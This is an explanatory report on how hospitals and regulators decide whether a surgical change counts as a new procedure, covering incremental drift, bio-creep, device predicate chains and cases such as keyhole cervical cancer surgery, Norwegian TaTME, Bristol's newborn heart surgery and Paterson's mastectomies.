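The Macquarie group planned a pilot, described by Blakely and colleagues, to find out whether surgical teams at one public and one private hospital in New South Wales could use the checklist consistently. Staff would first practise on invented scenarios and comment in interviews, focus groups and a survey. Then at least two members of the surgical team would separately complete the checklist for every operation, for six weeks or 100 operations at each hospital, whichever came first.

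The researchers planned to compare team members' answers with each other, and to compare the number of innovations the tool identified with the number found by the hospital's existing processes. They also planned to ask staff whether the tool identified innovations too often or too rarely. A single "no" would count as an innovation, so the pilot's main figure would have mixed true innovations with first local uses.

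Blakely and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They had no gold standard for what counts as innovation, so they could measure whether people agreed but not whether they were right. A checklist completed before an operation might miss changes the surgeon made during it. They also did not design the pilot to show whether using the tool affected patients' outcomes.

They expected to finish by December 2017. Macquarie University reports that Westmead Hospital in Sydney hosted a pilot in 2016 and 2017, but gives no results and names no second hospital. The programme in the IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Conference 2018* (2018) lists a September talk by Rogers in Bristol about the pilot. *Is this a new procedure or a variation?* (2018), a poster on testing the checklist's usability, was presented at a congress in Brisbane that October. The group does not appear to have published the findings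 in full.

The comparison between team members would have come close to showing whether surgeons can tell when they are doing something new. If a surgeon and a scrub nurse often gave different answers about the same operation, a rule that relied on the surgeon alone would look weak. The Royal College of Surgeons of England nonetheless included the tool in its 2019 guide, citing the plan for the pilot but no results. Macquarie University claims that the work is improving how hospitals and surgeons in many parts of the world identify innovation, but gives no figures.

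### Criticisms and replies

Birchley and colleagues think the Macquarie group did better conceptual work than earlier authors, whose definitions were mostly ad hoc, but they doubt that the tool is suitable for governing surgeons. They make four criticisms.

One objection is that "new" only restates "innovation". If a colleague tells you a technique is new, you can still sensibly ask whether it is an innovation, so replacing one word with the other explains little. This objection seems the least damaging of the four because the checklist breaks "new" into narrower questions, as Birchley and colleagues acknowledge, and some of those have factual answers. For example, a hospital could check its purchasing records to see whether it has used a device before.

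The criticism that newness is a matter of degree is harder to answer. Every new operation contains old techniques, such as dissection, and most build on earlier operations. Birchley and colleagues argue that a surgeon who wants to avoid scrutiny can exploit this by describing a change in terms of its familiar parts. The stitch example suggests that an honest surgeon could do the same by accident. The Macquarie group provides examples and follow-up questions, which the Royal College of Surgeons of England describes as a way to clarify the degree of change and the potential risks. But a hospital reaches the follow-up questions only after somebody has answered "no". The question about publishable results is also biased because, as Birchley and colleagues point out, failed innovations are less likely to be published.

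They also object that the tool produces many false positives and relies on the surgeon to pick them out, which returns the problem to the person the tool was supposed to help. The Macquarie group replies that the breadth is deliberate. Hutchison and colleagues wanted hospitals to be able to offer support whenever a surgeon did something new, and Blakely and colleagues stress that the tool is for flagging procedures, not for deciding definitively whether they are innovative. How much burden a false positive creates depends on whether it leads to a two-minute conversation or a committee hearing. Birchley and colleagues warn that treating every first local use as innovation could swamp reviewers with low-risk cases, though they accept that ignoring first local use would miss the learning curve. Without the pilot's figures, nobody outside the group can tell how large the burden would be.

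Finally, Birchley and colleagues argue that surgeons are poor judges of innovation in their own work. This is the criticism that bears most directly on rules that rely on self-reporting. Surgeons may have conflicts of interest, including wanting to build a career as an innovator, and they disagree about what innovation is. If newness depends on what one surgeon happens to know, two surgeons may also run the same risky experiment without hearing of each other. Birchley and colleagues see this as a strong reason for registries of innovations.

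Birchley and colleagues say the Macquarie group may be trying to meet this last criticism by having the whole theatre team use the tool. They doubt this will work, because hospital hierarchies may silence dissent and leave the surgeon with the final word. The pilot's design partly guarded against this. Team members were to complete their forms separately, and the researchers would record each person's job but not their name, so the results would have included a nurse's "no" even if the surgeon had answered "yes". In routine use, though, a hospital would have to act on that "no" before the operation, and in a small team the surgeon could probably guess who had written it.

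Macquarie University also suggests that patients use the two questions when they ask a surgeon how many similar procedures he or she has done. Patients are outside the theatre hierarchy, but they depend on the surgeon for the answer. Colleagues may too. A nurse can see an unfamiliar device on the instrument tray, but may not learn that the surgeon has changed the stitches until the operation has begun.

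## How do small changes add up without being reviewed?

Suppose the surgeon with the new stitch pattern keeps adjusting her operation. The next year she closes the bowel with one layer of stitches instead of two. Then she switches to a finer thread, and later she stops leaving a drain, a tube that carries fluid out of the abdomen after surgery. After eight years she has made eight changes, each of which she thought too small to mention.

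Her patients may now be having a materially different operation from the one researchers last evaluated, though she hasn't necessarily broken any rule. This is incremental drift, in which each change passes as minor but together they amount to something that would probably have gone to a committee if she had proposed it all at once.

### Why each change passes

A surgeon naturally compares a change with what she did last month, so a switch to finer thread looks trivial. Under NICE's wording, she should instead ask each time how far her whole operation has moved from the established one. But this question only comes up when she is considering a change, and then she is focused on that one change. Hospital rules based on first use are even less likely to catch accumulated changes, because each change becomes part of the baseline as soon as she has tried it on one patient.

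Because words such as "major" have no sharp boundary, a committee might agree that each of the eight changes is minor but that together they are major. The operation would then have become a new procedure, but nobody could say which change made it one. Birchley and colleagues describe an area of discretion between modifying a technique and doing something absolutely new. A surgeon who crosses that area with one large change has a fair chance of noticing, but one who crosses it through eight small changes may not.

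They also point out that the Macquarie checklist assumes innovation happens at a distinct moment, while the IDEAL framework treats it as a continuing process. Most hospital triggers resemble the checklist, since somebody has to identify when the procedure was new, and there may be no such moment when a procedure drifts.

The same person also classifies all eight changes. If a different colleague judged each one, a cautious judgement might offset an overconfident one, but a single surgeon has the same blind spots every year. She also sees a change's advantages sooner than its harms. A single layer of stitches saves a few minutes in every operation, but might cause an extra leak in only one of every 250 patients. She will therefore tend to keep changes that make the operation quicker or easier, including some that make it slightly more dangerous.

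Even if a surgeon reports every change, a reviewer who considers them one at a time could miss how they interact. Suppose one layer of stitches leaks slightly more often than two, which matters little as long as a drain reveals the leak early. Suppose also that leaving out the drain matters little as long as there are two layers of stitches, because they hardly ever leak. Each change is safe by itself, but a patient who gets both has a weaker join and no early warning of a leak. Birchley and colleagues want reviewers to assess the risk of untried combinations even when surgeons have already tested the components, but hospital policies rarely cover combinations.

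Nor are the hospital's records likely to reveal the problem later, because they count all the versions as one operation.

Meanwhile, other surgeons may copy her. A technique can become established because many surgeons use it, even if nobody has compared it with the older one. After that, NICE will look at it only if somebody produces evidence of a problem, and an unlabelled change generates very little evidence. The IDEAL definition of innovation has a similar gap. If all her colleagues adopt the new version, it no longer differs from local practice and so stops counting as an innovation, even if nobody has described its outcomes.

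### Eight changes to one operation

The combined effect could be large and hard to notice. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4% of patients have a serious complication after the original operation, and each of the eight changes raises the rate by a tenth of its current value. The first change raises it to 4.4%, the second to 4.84%, and the eighth to about 8.6% (4% × 1.1⁸), more than double the original rate.

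The table lists how many patients a study would need to detect different parts of this rise. The calculation assumes 80% power, so the study would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. It also assumes a two-sided 5% test, which would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty if there were none.

| Comparison | Complication rates | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
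| Original operation and first change | 4.0% and 4.4% | About 39,000 |
| Seventh change and eighth change | 7.8% and 8.6% | About 19,000 |
| Original operation and fourth change | 4.0% and 5.9% | About 2,100 |
| Original operation and eighth change | 4.0% and 8.6% | About 440 |

A team that did 100 of these operations a year would need almost 400 years to collect one of the groups for the first comparison. Nobody can reasonably expect a surgeon to notice a difference that small, or a hospital to run a trial of it. A study about a ninetieth of the size would detect the whole rise, but only if it compared the current version with the original. A surgeon who compared each version only with the previous one could do careful studies for her entire career and never find the rise.

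Pooling the results makes the rise even harder to see. If she had used the original and all eight later versions on equal numbers of patients, her overall complication rate would be about 6%. She could honestly quote that figure to her next patient, whose risk would be 8.6%. Better aftercare could also hide part of the rise. If improvements in aftercare over those years prevented a third of all complications, the latest version's recorded rate would be about 5.7%, and the surgeon might blame the remaining rise on sicker patients.

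Small changes can also add up to an improvement. If each of the eight changes had lowered the rate by a tenth, it would have fallen from 4% to about 1.7%. If four had lowered it by a tenth and four had raised it by a tenth, it would have barely changed, ending at about 3.8%. Much surgical progress has presumably come about this way, and a rule requiring a trial of every step would have stopped that too. But without a comparison with the original, surgeons may believe their operation has improved whether it has got better or worse.

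### Bio-creep

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in drug trials. Giving patients a placebo is often unethical when an effective treatment already exists, so researchers compare a new treatment with the existing one. If the new treatment is safer, cheaper or easier to take, they may only need to show that it is not much less effective. Such a study is called a non-inferiority trial, and its margin is the largest loss of benefit the researchers will accept.

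D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) set out the non-inferiority test in *Non-inferiority trials*. C is the success rate with the current treatment, T is the rate with the new one, and M is the margin. The new treatment passes if researchers can be confident that C − T is smaller than M, which means that the upper end of the confidence interval for C − T is below M.

Suppose the current drug cures 80% of patients, a placebo cures 55%, and the margin is 10 percentage points. A second drug that cures 75% may well pass if the trial is large enough. A third drug, which cures 70%, is then compared with the second, and so on. Through this gradual loss of effectiveness, called bio-creep, the sixth drug cures 55% of patients, no more than the placebo, although each drug was only five points worse than the one before.

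D'Agostino and colleagues called bio-creep a real possibility but thought researchers could easily address it by always using the best available treatment as the comparator. In the example, researchers would compare the sixth drug with the first, and it would fail. But investigators don't have to use the best comparator, and they may not have the data to identify it. A narrower margin would also reduce the danger but require larger trials. If two treatments each succeed in 70% of patients, a trial needs about 400 patients with a margin of 15 percentage points and about 900 with a margin of 10.

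*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to find out how often bio-creep might happen. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the next ten compared a new drug with an approved one, usually the one that appeared most effective. Every trial had 500 patients in each group, and a new drug had to keep at least half of the existing drug's estimated benefit. The researchers ran 1,000 chains for each combination of assumptions.

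The first drug worked, since patients on the placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients who took it. The researchers counted a later drug as ineffective if the same ratio for that drug was 1.1 or less, and as harmful if it was below 1.

| Assumptions (with the statistics done correctly) | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
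| Each drug's effect stays constant | 0–6.0% | 0–1.0% |
| Effects vary at random between trials | 0–13.3% | 0–3.1% |
| Effects decline steadily | 0–16.3% | 0–4.9% |
| Effects decline steadily, and new drugs are on average slightly worse than the current standard | 19.2% and 23.3% | 9.9% and 12.7% |

Bio-creep was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant, and it didn't happen at all in several settings where the new drugs were nearly as good as the first. It became more common when effects declined, which Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated by reducing the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. That share might fall if people stopped joining trials once they had found a drug that worked for them. A weak drug can look almost as good as a strong one when neither does much for most patients. Larger trials reduced bio-creep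 but did not eliminate it.

The bottom row of the table most resembles the bowel operation. In that row, patients on a typical new drug had the bad outcome about a tenth more often than patients on the current standard. The two figures in each cell come from settings where the new drugs varied little in quality. When they varied widely, making the typical drug track the current standard reduced bio-creep instead, at least in the settings where new drugs were on average as good as the standard.

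The first trial's result also mattered. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, chains that later approved an ineffective drug tended to begin with a trial that overestimated the first drug's benefit. The first ineffective drug usually appeared late, at a median of the ninth trial, though only 19 chains approved one. Surgery could have the same problem if the earliest published results come from unusually skilled surgeons.

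These simulations may make surgical drift look less likely than it is. The simulated researchers combined each result with the earlier trials to estimate how the new drug would have done against a placebo, instead of only comparing it with the previous drug. They also allowed for the uncertainty in that estimate. In simulations without that allowance, up to 48% of chains approved an ineffective drug and up to 36% approved a harmful one. A surgeon who changes her stitches has no such estimate, and usually no trial of the change.

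The definition of failure was also strict, so a drug could lose much of the original benefit without counting as ineffective. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) uses a broader definition, under which bio-creep has occurred if newly approved treatments provide meaningfully less benefit.

Real trials have weaknesses that the simulations left out. A drug that is worse by the full non-inferiority margin should pass only about 2.5% of the time. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, this can rise to 8–10% if a tenth of the patients switch to the other treatment but are still counted in their original group, because switching makes the two groups more alike. The same thing happens in a surgical trial when a surgeon begins one operation and has to finish with the other.

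Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials, most of them of drugs. For each trial, they estimated the chance that a treatment that passed was less effective than the existing one. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were less effective. If only half were, the average chance fell to 36%. The trials filtered out some of the less effective treatments, but under the researchers' middle assumption, most did not filter out enough to prevent an average decline in effectiveness.

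*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that bio-creep, which can happen with drugs, also occurred regularly in simulated updates to medical software when the approval rules did not limit errors.

### Devices compared with earlier devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices by chained comparison, through a route known as 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that this means at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, so a device can have a long line of predecessors that nobody tested in a clinical trial.

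In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such line, that of DePuy's ASR XL hip, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. The hip's ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices, among them 52 versions of the cup that fits into the pelvis and 15 heads and sleeves for the thigh bone. By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients with the hip needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide that year.

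The line ended with three metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had used before 1976. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report from a society for regulatory professionals, manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because they failed much more often than other hips. Equivalence to them was therefore no reassurance. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a manufacturer could still claim equivalence to a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA had ordered the device off the market or a court had ruled against it.

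The FDA accepted the ASR XL hip even though no earlier device had combined its surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size. RAPS reports that the agency accepted each feature because it resembled something in an earlier device.

Vaginal mesh, which surgeons use to support pelvic organs that have dropped out of place (prolapse), has a similar history. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately depended on Mersilene Mesh, cleared in 1985, and the ProteGen Sling, cleared in 1996. They found no clinical trial evidence in the applications for any of the 61. For the 29 products they could match to a randomised trial, the first results appeared between one and 14 years after clearance, with a median of five.

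Manufacturers could change the material from one mesh to the next. Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling was polyester, but later vaginal meshes are typically polypropylene, according to CTV News' *Inadequate surgical mesh regulation put women at risk*. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* reports that ProteGen was removed from the market after complications increased, although other meshes had gained clearance based on it.

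The FDA tried to collect the missing evidence afterwards. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 orders from 2012 that required manufacturers to study mesh devices already in use. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in 26 it changed the device's stated use so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 only seven studies were recruiting patients, and none had reported outcomes. Withdrawing the devices may have protected future patients, but it meant nobody would find out how well most of them worked in the women who already had them.

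A reviewer who reads only one application sees little of the chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes of all kinds that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Manufacturers typically cited a single predicate, but the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. These are undercounts because the researchers could not identify the predicates of 128 devices in the network.

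A device with 95 ancestors is not necessarily the result of 95 successive changes, because one device may cite several others. A long chain also does not prove that the latest device is bad. Descendants of ProteGen include an early version of the sling, a tape that surgeons place under the urethra to treat urine leakage, and Heneghan and colleagues cite evidence that such slings are safe and effective. Establishing that required testing the slings, because their ancestry could not show it.

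The device route is stricter than the rules for operations in one way, because a regulator considers each new device that goes through it. Even so, over time the FDA cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, attributes this partly to vague terms. The FDA had no clear official definition of "intended use" or "indications for use", and reviewers interpreted both terms inconsistently.

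### New uses for a familiar technique

An indication can widen just as gradually. Surgeons had used Mersilene Mesh to repair hernias since 1954. By the 1970s they were also using grafts and mesh to repair prolapse through the abdomen, and later through the vagina, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. The FDA cleared the first mesh designed specifically for prolapse in 2001, and manufacturers eventually developed about 100 synthetic meshes for it, despite limited evidence.

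Each extension must have seemed reasonable, because in a prolapse, as in a hernia, an organ pushes through weakened tissue, which mesh strengthens. But according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor when it served as the predicate for ProteGen. Mesh in the vaginal wall can wear through into the vagina, a complication that decades of experience with hernias would not have revealed.

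A hospital could have noticed that mesh operations had moved to a different part of the body, though few hospital policies address that. It is harder to notice when a surgeon widens an indication by offering the same operation to patients who are each a little older or sicker than the last, because there may never be a first patient for whom the indication is recognisably new.

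## Which changes treated as minor altered patients' outcomes?

Surgeons have sometimes discovered, years after adopting a variation on a standard operation, that more patients died because of it. The best evidence comes from cervical cancer surgery, because researchers eventually tested one such variation in a randomised trial.

### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

Surgeons usually treat early cervical cancer with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb, the cervix, the top of the vagina and the tissue alongside. For decades they did this through a long cut in the abdomen. Nezhat and colleagues performed the first keyhole version in 1989, according to *Management of Early-Stage Cervical Cancer*. It removed the same tissue for the same disease, so it was natural to think of it as the old operation done through smaller cuts.

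The profession judged keyhole surgery mainly through studies of past patients' records. *Surgical Treatment for Early Cervical Cancer in the HPV Era* reports that these studies found less blood loss, shorter hospital stays and fewer complications than with open surgery, and no worse survival. American and European guidelines came to include keyhole surgery as an option. But the studies' main purpose was not to find out whether the cancer came back. Surgeons may also have chosen keyhole surgery for patients with smaller tumours, which would have made it look better than it was.

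By 2018, surgeons had accepted the keyhole approach for more than two decades, according to *Current Updates on Surgical Management of Patients with Early-Stage Cervical Cancer*. Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques* puts the keyhole share of radical hysterectomies for cervical cancer at nearly 75%.

Researchers running the Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial expected to confirm that keyhole surgery was no worse than open surgery. According to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*, 33 centres around the world randomly assigned 312 women to open surgery and 319 to keyhole surgery between June 2008 and June 2017. About one in six of the keyhole operations used a robot. The main measure was disease-free survival, the share of women alive with no return of the cancer.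 The trial's safety committee stopped it early because more women were dying in the keyhole group.

The first results appeared in 2018. For the final analysis, the researchers followed all eligible participants to four and a half years.

| Measure | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free at 3 years (first results) | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Alive at 3 years (first results) | 99.0% | 93.8% |
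| Disease-free at 4.5 years (first results) | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| Disease-free at 4.5 years (final analysis) | 96% | 85% |
| Alive at 4.5 years (final analysis) | 96.2% | 90.6% |

On the final figures, about one extra woman died for every 18 assigned to keyhole surgery. The cancer also tended to return in a worse form. Houston Methodist's *Outcomes Research* puts the rate of recurrence as carcinomatosis (widespread tumour deposits) at 23% after keyhole surgery and 9% after open surgery. These are presumably shares of the recurrences, since far fewer than 23% of the women relapsed.

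The first results probably exaggerated the effect on deaths. *Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer* gives a hazard ratio of 6.0, meaning women in the keyhole group died at six times the rate of the others. Few women had died by then, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.8 to 20.3. In the final analysis, the risk of death was about three times as high in the keyhole group, and the gap in disease-free survival had hardly changed.

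Some specialists blamed the surgeons rather than the keyhole route. *The role of minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*, a position document from European societies for keyhole and robotic gynaecology, points out that all the recurrences came from 14 of the 33 centres. To take part, a centre had to submit two unedited videos and the results of at least ten keyhole radical hysterectomies, but it is unclear how the organisers judged the videos or how many surgeons they turned away.

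The clustering of recurrences is weaker evidence than it seems, because a centre that treated only a few of the women could easily have had none by luck. Better surgeons might have avoided the extra deaths, but the surgeons in the trial had at least passed a check, and patients elsewhere could not count on that.

The trial also did not settle whether using a robot would avoid the problem, because its robotic group had only 50 women. Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports the first results of RACC, a trial that randomly assigned 900 patients to robot-assisted or open surgery. Complications during the operation affected 5.7% of the robotic group and 10.0% of the open group, but most of the difference was in less serious events. About a third of each group had a complication within 30 days of surgery.

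The RACC researchers are still following patients to see whether the cancer returns, and these early results shouldn't be used to judge recurrence. Keyhole surgery had also looked good on blood loss and complications before any trial measured survival. Another robotic trial, ROCC, is due to enrol 840 patients and finish in August 2028, according to OCRA's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer*.

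Some current rules would have covered the switch to keyhole surgery. One hospital in the study by Cousins and colleagues counted any move from open to endoscopic surgery as new. NICE's rule on variations would also apply, provided somebody recognised that the route might affect survival. NHS's *Regulation* requires that a new procedure "not yet be considered standard clinical practice", but keyhole radical hysterectomy was in the guidelines before the trial reported, so by then it may no longer have counted as new. A committee reviewing it earlier would have found mostly favourable studies, so its review would have protected patients only if it had led to a trial.

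### The same change in rectal cancer

Surgeons made a very similar change when they began using keyhole surgery for rectal cancer, and randomised trials supported it. *Hand-Assisted Laparoscopic Rectal Resection* cites two trials that compared keyhole with open surgery. In COLOR II, 5.0% of patients in each group had a local recurrence (cancer returning near its original site) after three years, and survival was 86.7% with keyhole surgery and 83.6% with open surgery. In COREAN, local recurrence after ten years was 3.4% with keyhole surgery and 8.9% with open surgery, and survival differed by less than three percentage points.

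The later switch from ordinary keyhole surgery to robotic surgery for rectal cancer may have improved results. *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* combined two trials with three-year results. Local recurrence was 1.8% after robotic surgery and 4.2% after keyhole surgery, although overall survival did not differ significantly.

The changes to the cervical and rectal operations look much alike in written descriptions. In both, the surgeon replaces a long cut with several small ones to remove a cancer from the pelvis. A committee that classed both changes as minor would have been wrong about the cervical operation and right about the rectal one, and it could not have told them apart from the descriptions.

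### Removing the rectum from below

The standard operation for rectal cancer is total mesorectal excision (TME), in which the surgeon removes the rectum and the fatty tissue around it. Norway introduced TME in 1993 as a national project, with a registry and courses for surgeons and pathologists. *Trial of new surgical and invasive methods*, part of a report by Norway's healthcare investigation board (Ukom), cites an evaluation of 1993 to 1999 which found that local recurrence fell from 28% to 8% and five-year survival among patients under 75 rose from 55% to 71%.

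TME is hard to do by keyhole surgery in some patients, such as obese men, because the surgeon has to work deep in the pelvis. Around 2010, surgeons developed transanal TME, or TaTME, in which they do part of the operation through the anus. It combined familiar steps, and surgeons at the four hospitals that did most of Norway's TaTME operations already had experience of keyhole surgery and of operating through the anus with a camera.

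Seven Norwegian hospitals took up TaTME between October 2014 and January 2018. Each department made its own decision, without national coordination like that of 1993. Ukom's *The history of taTME in Norway* (2022) explains that, because the method was still under development, the 2017 national guidelines called for surgeons to use it only in clinical trials and to inform patients thoroughly. Only one hospital told Ukom that it had started TaTME as part of a trial. Most of the 157 patients heard about the method's status only in conversation.

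The hospitals that started using the method without a trial thought it was well enough documented and that following patients in local quality registries was sufficient. One of the seven carried out the short assessment that Norwegian hospitals can use for new methods, but only after it had started using the method in operations. The assessment concerned the resources needed for equipment.

One hospital did apply to a Norwegian research ethics committee, in February 2019, after surgeons had suspended TaTME. It wanted approval to send patients' data to an international registry, to which it had already sent some. The committee concluded that the project was quality assurance of an established treatment and did not need its approval. NICE had taken almost the opposite view in March 2015, when it found the evidence for TaTME limited in quantity and quality. It required surgeons to inform senior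 management, explain the uncertainty to patients in writing and monitor the results.

The form for Norway's colorectal cancer registry had no box for TaTME, so the registry's data could not reveal a problem with it. Ukom's *Lack of a national overview of patients who underwent taTME* (2022) calls the discovery of the harm "almost a coincidence". Hospitals in the south-east, where most of the operations took place, sent every patient with recurrent rectal cancer to the Radium Hospital in Oslo. Surgeons there noticed that several patients with severe recurrences had recently had TaTME, and they raised this at a national meeting in April 2018.

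*Norwegian moratorium on transanal total mesorectal excision*, by Larsen, Pfeffer and Kørner, reports that a quick count found at least ten local recurrences, or 9.5%. The cancer returned after a median of 11 months and grew rapidly in several parts of the pelvis at once, which is unusual after total mesorectal excision. Surgeons agreed to suspend the transanal method that autumn.

The full audit, *Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer has been suspended in Norway* (2019), found local recurrence in 12 of the 157 patients (7.6%). Many had not yet been followed for long, so the researchers also estimated the recurrence rate at 2.4 years, which was 11.6% after TaTME and 2.4% in the national registry. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the hazard ratio was 6.7 (confidence interval 2.9 to 15.3). Leaks that required another operation were also more common after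 TaTME, at 8.4% compared with 4.5%.

Earlier studies had mostly examined the removed tissue, including whether its edges were free of cancer. Larsen and colleagues point out that this could miss a problem with how the steps of the operation worked together. During TaTME, the surgeon closes the rectum with a purse-string stitch and works below it while gas flows through the area. If the stitch is loose, cancer cells might escape into the pelvis, and a pathologist could not detect that from the removed tissue. Nobody has established that escaped cells caused the Norwegian recurrences.

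Other centres had very different results. *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation* covers the first ten patients at each of 12 Dutch centres, and *The learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer* covers a larger Dutch group. The Canadian figures come from *Association of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision With Local Recurrence of Rectal Cancer*.

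| Patients who had TaTME | Local recurrence |
|---|---|
| Norway: all 157 patients | 11.6% at 2.4 years (estimate) |
| Netherlands: first ten patients at each of 12 centres (120) | 10.0%, with a median follow-up of about 22 months |
| Netherlands: all patients at six centres (624) | 6.6% at 3 years (estimate) |
| Canada: patients at eight high-volume academic hospitals (608) | About 4% at 3 years |

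Experience seems to explain much of this variation. *Essential Updates 2024–2026*, a review of colorectal cancer surgery, reports that recurrence in a Dutch audit fell from 12.5% in the early learning phase to 3.4% later. In Norway, three of the seven hospitals stopped after five operations between them, and the other four averaged 38 each. The Dutch auditors counted experience as prolonged only from the 41st case, so most Norwegian patients probably had surgery before their hospital reached that point.

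Training alone was not enough to prevent early recurrences, since the Dutch centres had a structured programme with supervisors and still had a 10% recurrence rate. Some Norwegian surgeons also doubt that inexperience was the main cause, because the cancer returned in patients of experienced surgeons too.

Randomised trials have been more reassuring. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Transanal vs Laparoscopic Total Mesorectal Excision and 3-Year Disease-Free Survival* that 82.1% of patients in the TaLaR trial were disease-free three years after TaTME, compared with 79.4% after keyhole TME. TaTME comfortably met the trial's non-inferiority test, but the margin was a generous ten percentage points and the surgeons worked in experienced centres. *Quality of life, bowel dysfunction, and long-term oncological outcomes* reports a smaller trial in which the cancer returned locally in only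 five of 101 patients, too few to show whether the two methods differed in local recurrence.

The larger COLOR III trial has so far produced only short-term results, and its three-year recurrence figures are not yet available. Surgeons had to switch to another approach in 1% of TaTME operations and 17% of keyhole ones, according to ReachMD.

TaTME therefore looks acceptable when experienced surgeons perform it, and dangerous when several hospitals each start it with a few patients and no shared record. English hospital policies include triggers that fit this case: first use by the hospital or surgeon, a need for extra training, and uncertain outcomes. A few also mention combinations of treatments. In Norway, the national guidelines had described the problem by 2017, but hospitals could disregard them. The investigation board concluded that surgeons should normally introduce poorly documented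 methods through a clinical trial, because following patients in a quality registry is not enough.

### Newborn heart surgery at Bristol

In 1992, Janardan Dhasmana, a surgeon at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, began performing arterial switches on newborns, having performed them on older babies and children since 1988. The operation corrects a defect in which the heart's two main arteries are attached to the wrong chambers. The surgeon cuts both arteries, swaps them and reattaches the tiny coronary vessels that supply the heart muscle, which are even smaller in newborns. Nine of the 13 newborns died, and he stopped in 1993.

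The operation had the same name and main steps, and surgeons elsewhere were already doing it in newborns with far fewer deaths. No outside body had to approve extending it to newborns. The surgeon's results in older children had also been poor, so the patients' age cannot account for all of the deaths.

Ian Kennedy's public inquiry, which reported in 2001, looked at children's heart surgery in Bristol as a whole. It estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery there than expected at a typical unit. That figure covers many operations besides the switch. The inquiry also found serious faults in how the hospital organised and monitored the service, so it would be wrong to attribute all of those deaths to a failure to recognise a new procedure.

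Kennedy's inquiry recommended that before clinicians try a new, previously untried invasive procedure, they satisfy a research ethics committee that it is justified and in the patient's interests. Taken literally, this rule would not have covered the newborns, because the operation was new only to Bristol. The inquiry also recommended that experienced colleagues directly supervise anyone doing a procedure for the first time, which fits this case better.

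A rule about new indications would probably have caught the change, though most current hospital policies lack one. The Macquarie checklist would also have caught it, because it includes a question about whether the hospital routinely uses the technique in patients of that age. A rule about the surgeon's first use of a technique might have missed it, since Dhasmana could truthfully have said he had done arterial switches before.

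### Paterson's mastectomies

A mastectomy for cancer is meant to remove as much of the breast tissue as possible. In his "cleavage-sparing mastectomy", the breast surgeon Ian Paterson left some tissue behind to preserve the patient's cleavage, which meant that cancer could remain or return there. His patients had agreed to a mastectomy, and most had no way of knowing that they had received a less complete operation.

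In a 2013 report, Kennedy also reviewed how Paterson's NHS employer, the Heart of England trust, had responded. Colleagues raised concerns in 2003 and again in 2007. The trust then told Paterson to stop leaving tissue behind but did not suspend him until 2011. Kennedy criticised managers for handling the matter largely as a personnel problem when patients were at risk. He concluded that the women had not properly consented, because they had agreed to a different operation.

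The definition failed because "mastectomy" covered both the standard operation and Paterson's version, which left tissue behind. That tissue could clearly affect whether the cancer returned, so NICE's rule on variations would have applied, as would a hospital rule on major modifications. But both rules would have depended on Paterson to report what he was doing. A colleague who saw the remaining tissue could have reported an unapproved procedure only if somebody had already decided that Paterson's version was a separate procedure and not a badly done mastectomy.

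In 2017, a jury convicted him of wounding ten private patients through operations they did not need, which was a separate matter from the incomplete mastectomies. An independent inquiry chaired by Bishop Graham James covered both, and in 2020 it reported failures across the NHS and the private sector. A better definition of a new procedure would have done little to prevent the needless operations, because he lied to patients about whether they needed surgery. It might have stopped the incomplete mastectomies sooner, because other clinicians had noticed them years before his suspension.

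### How often is the label wrong?

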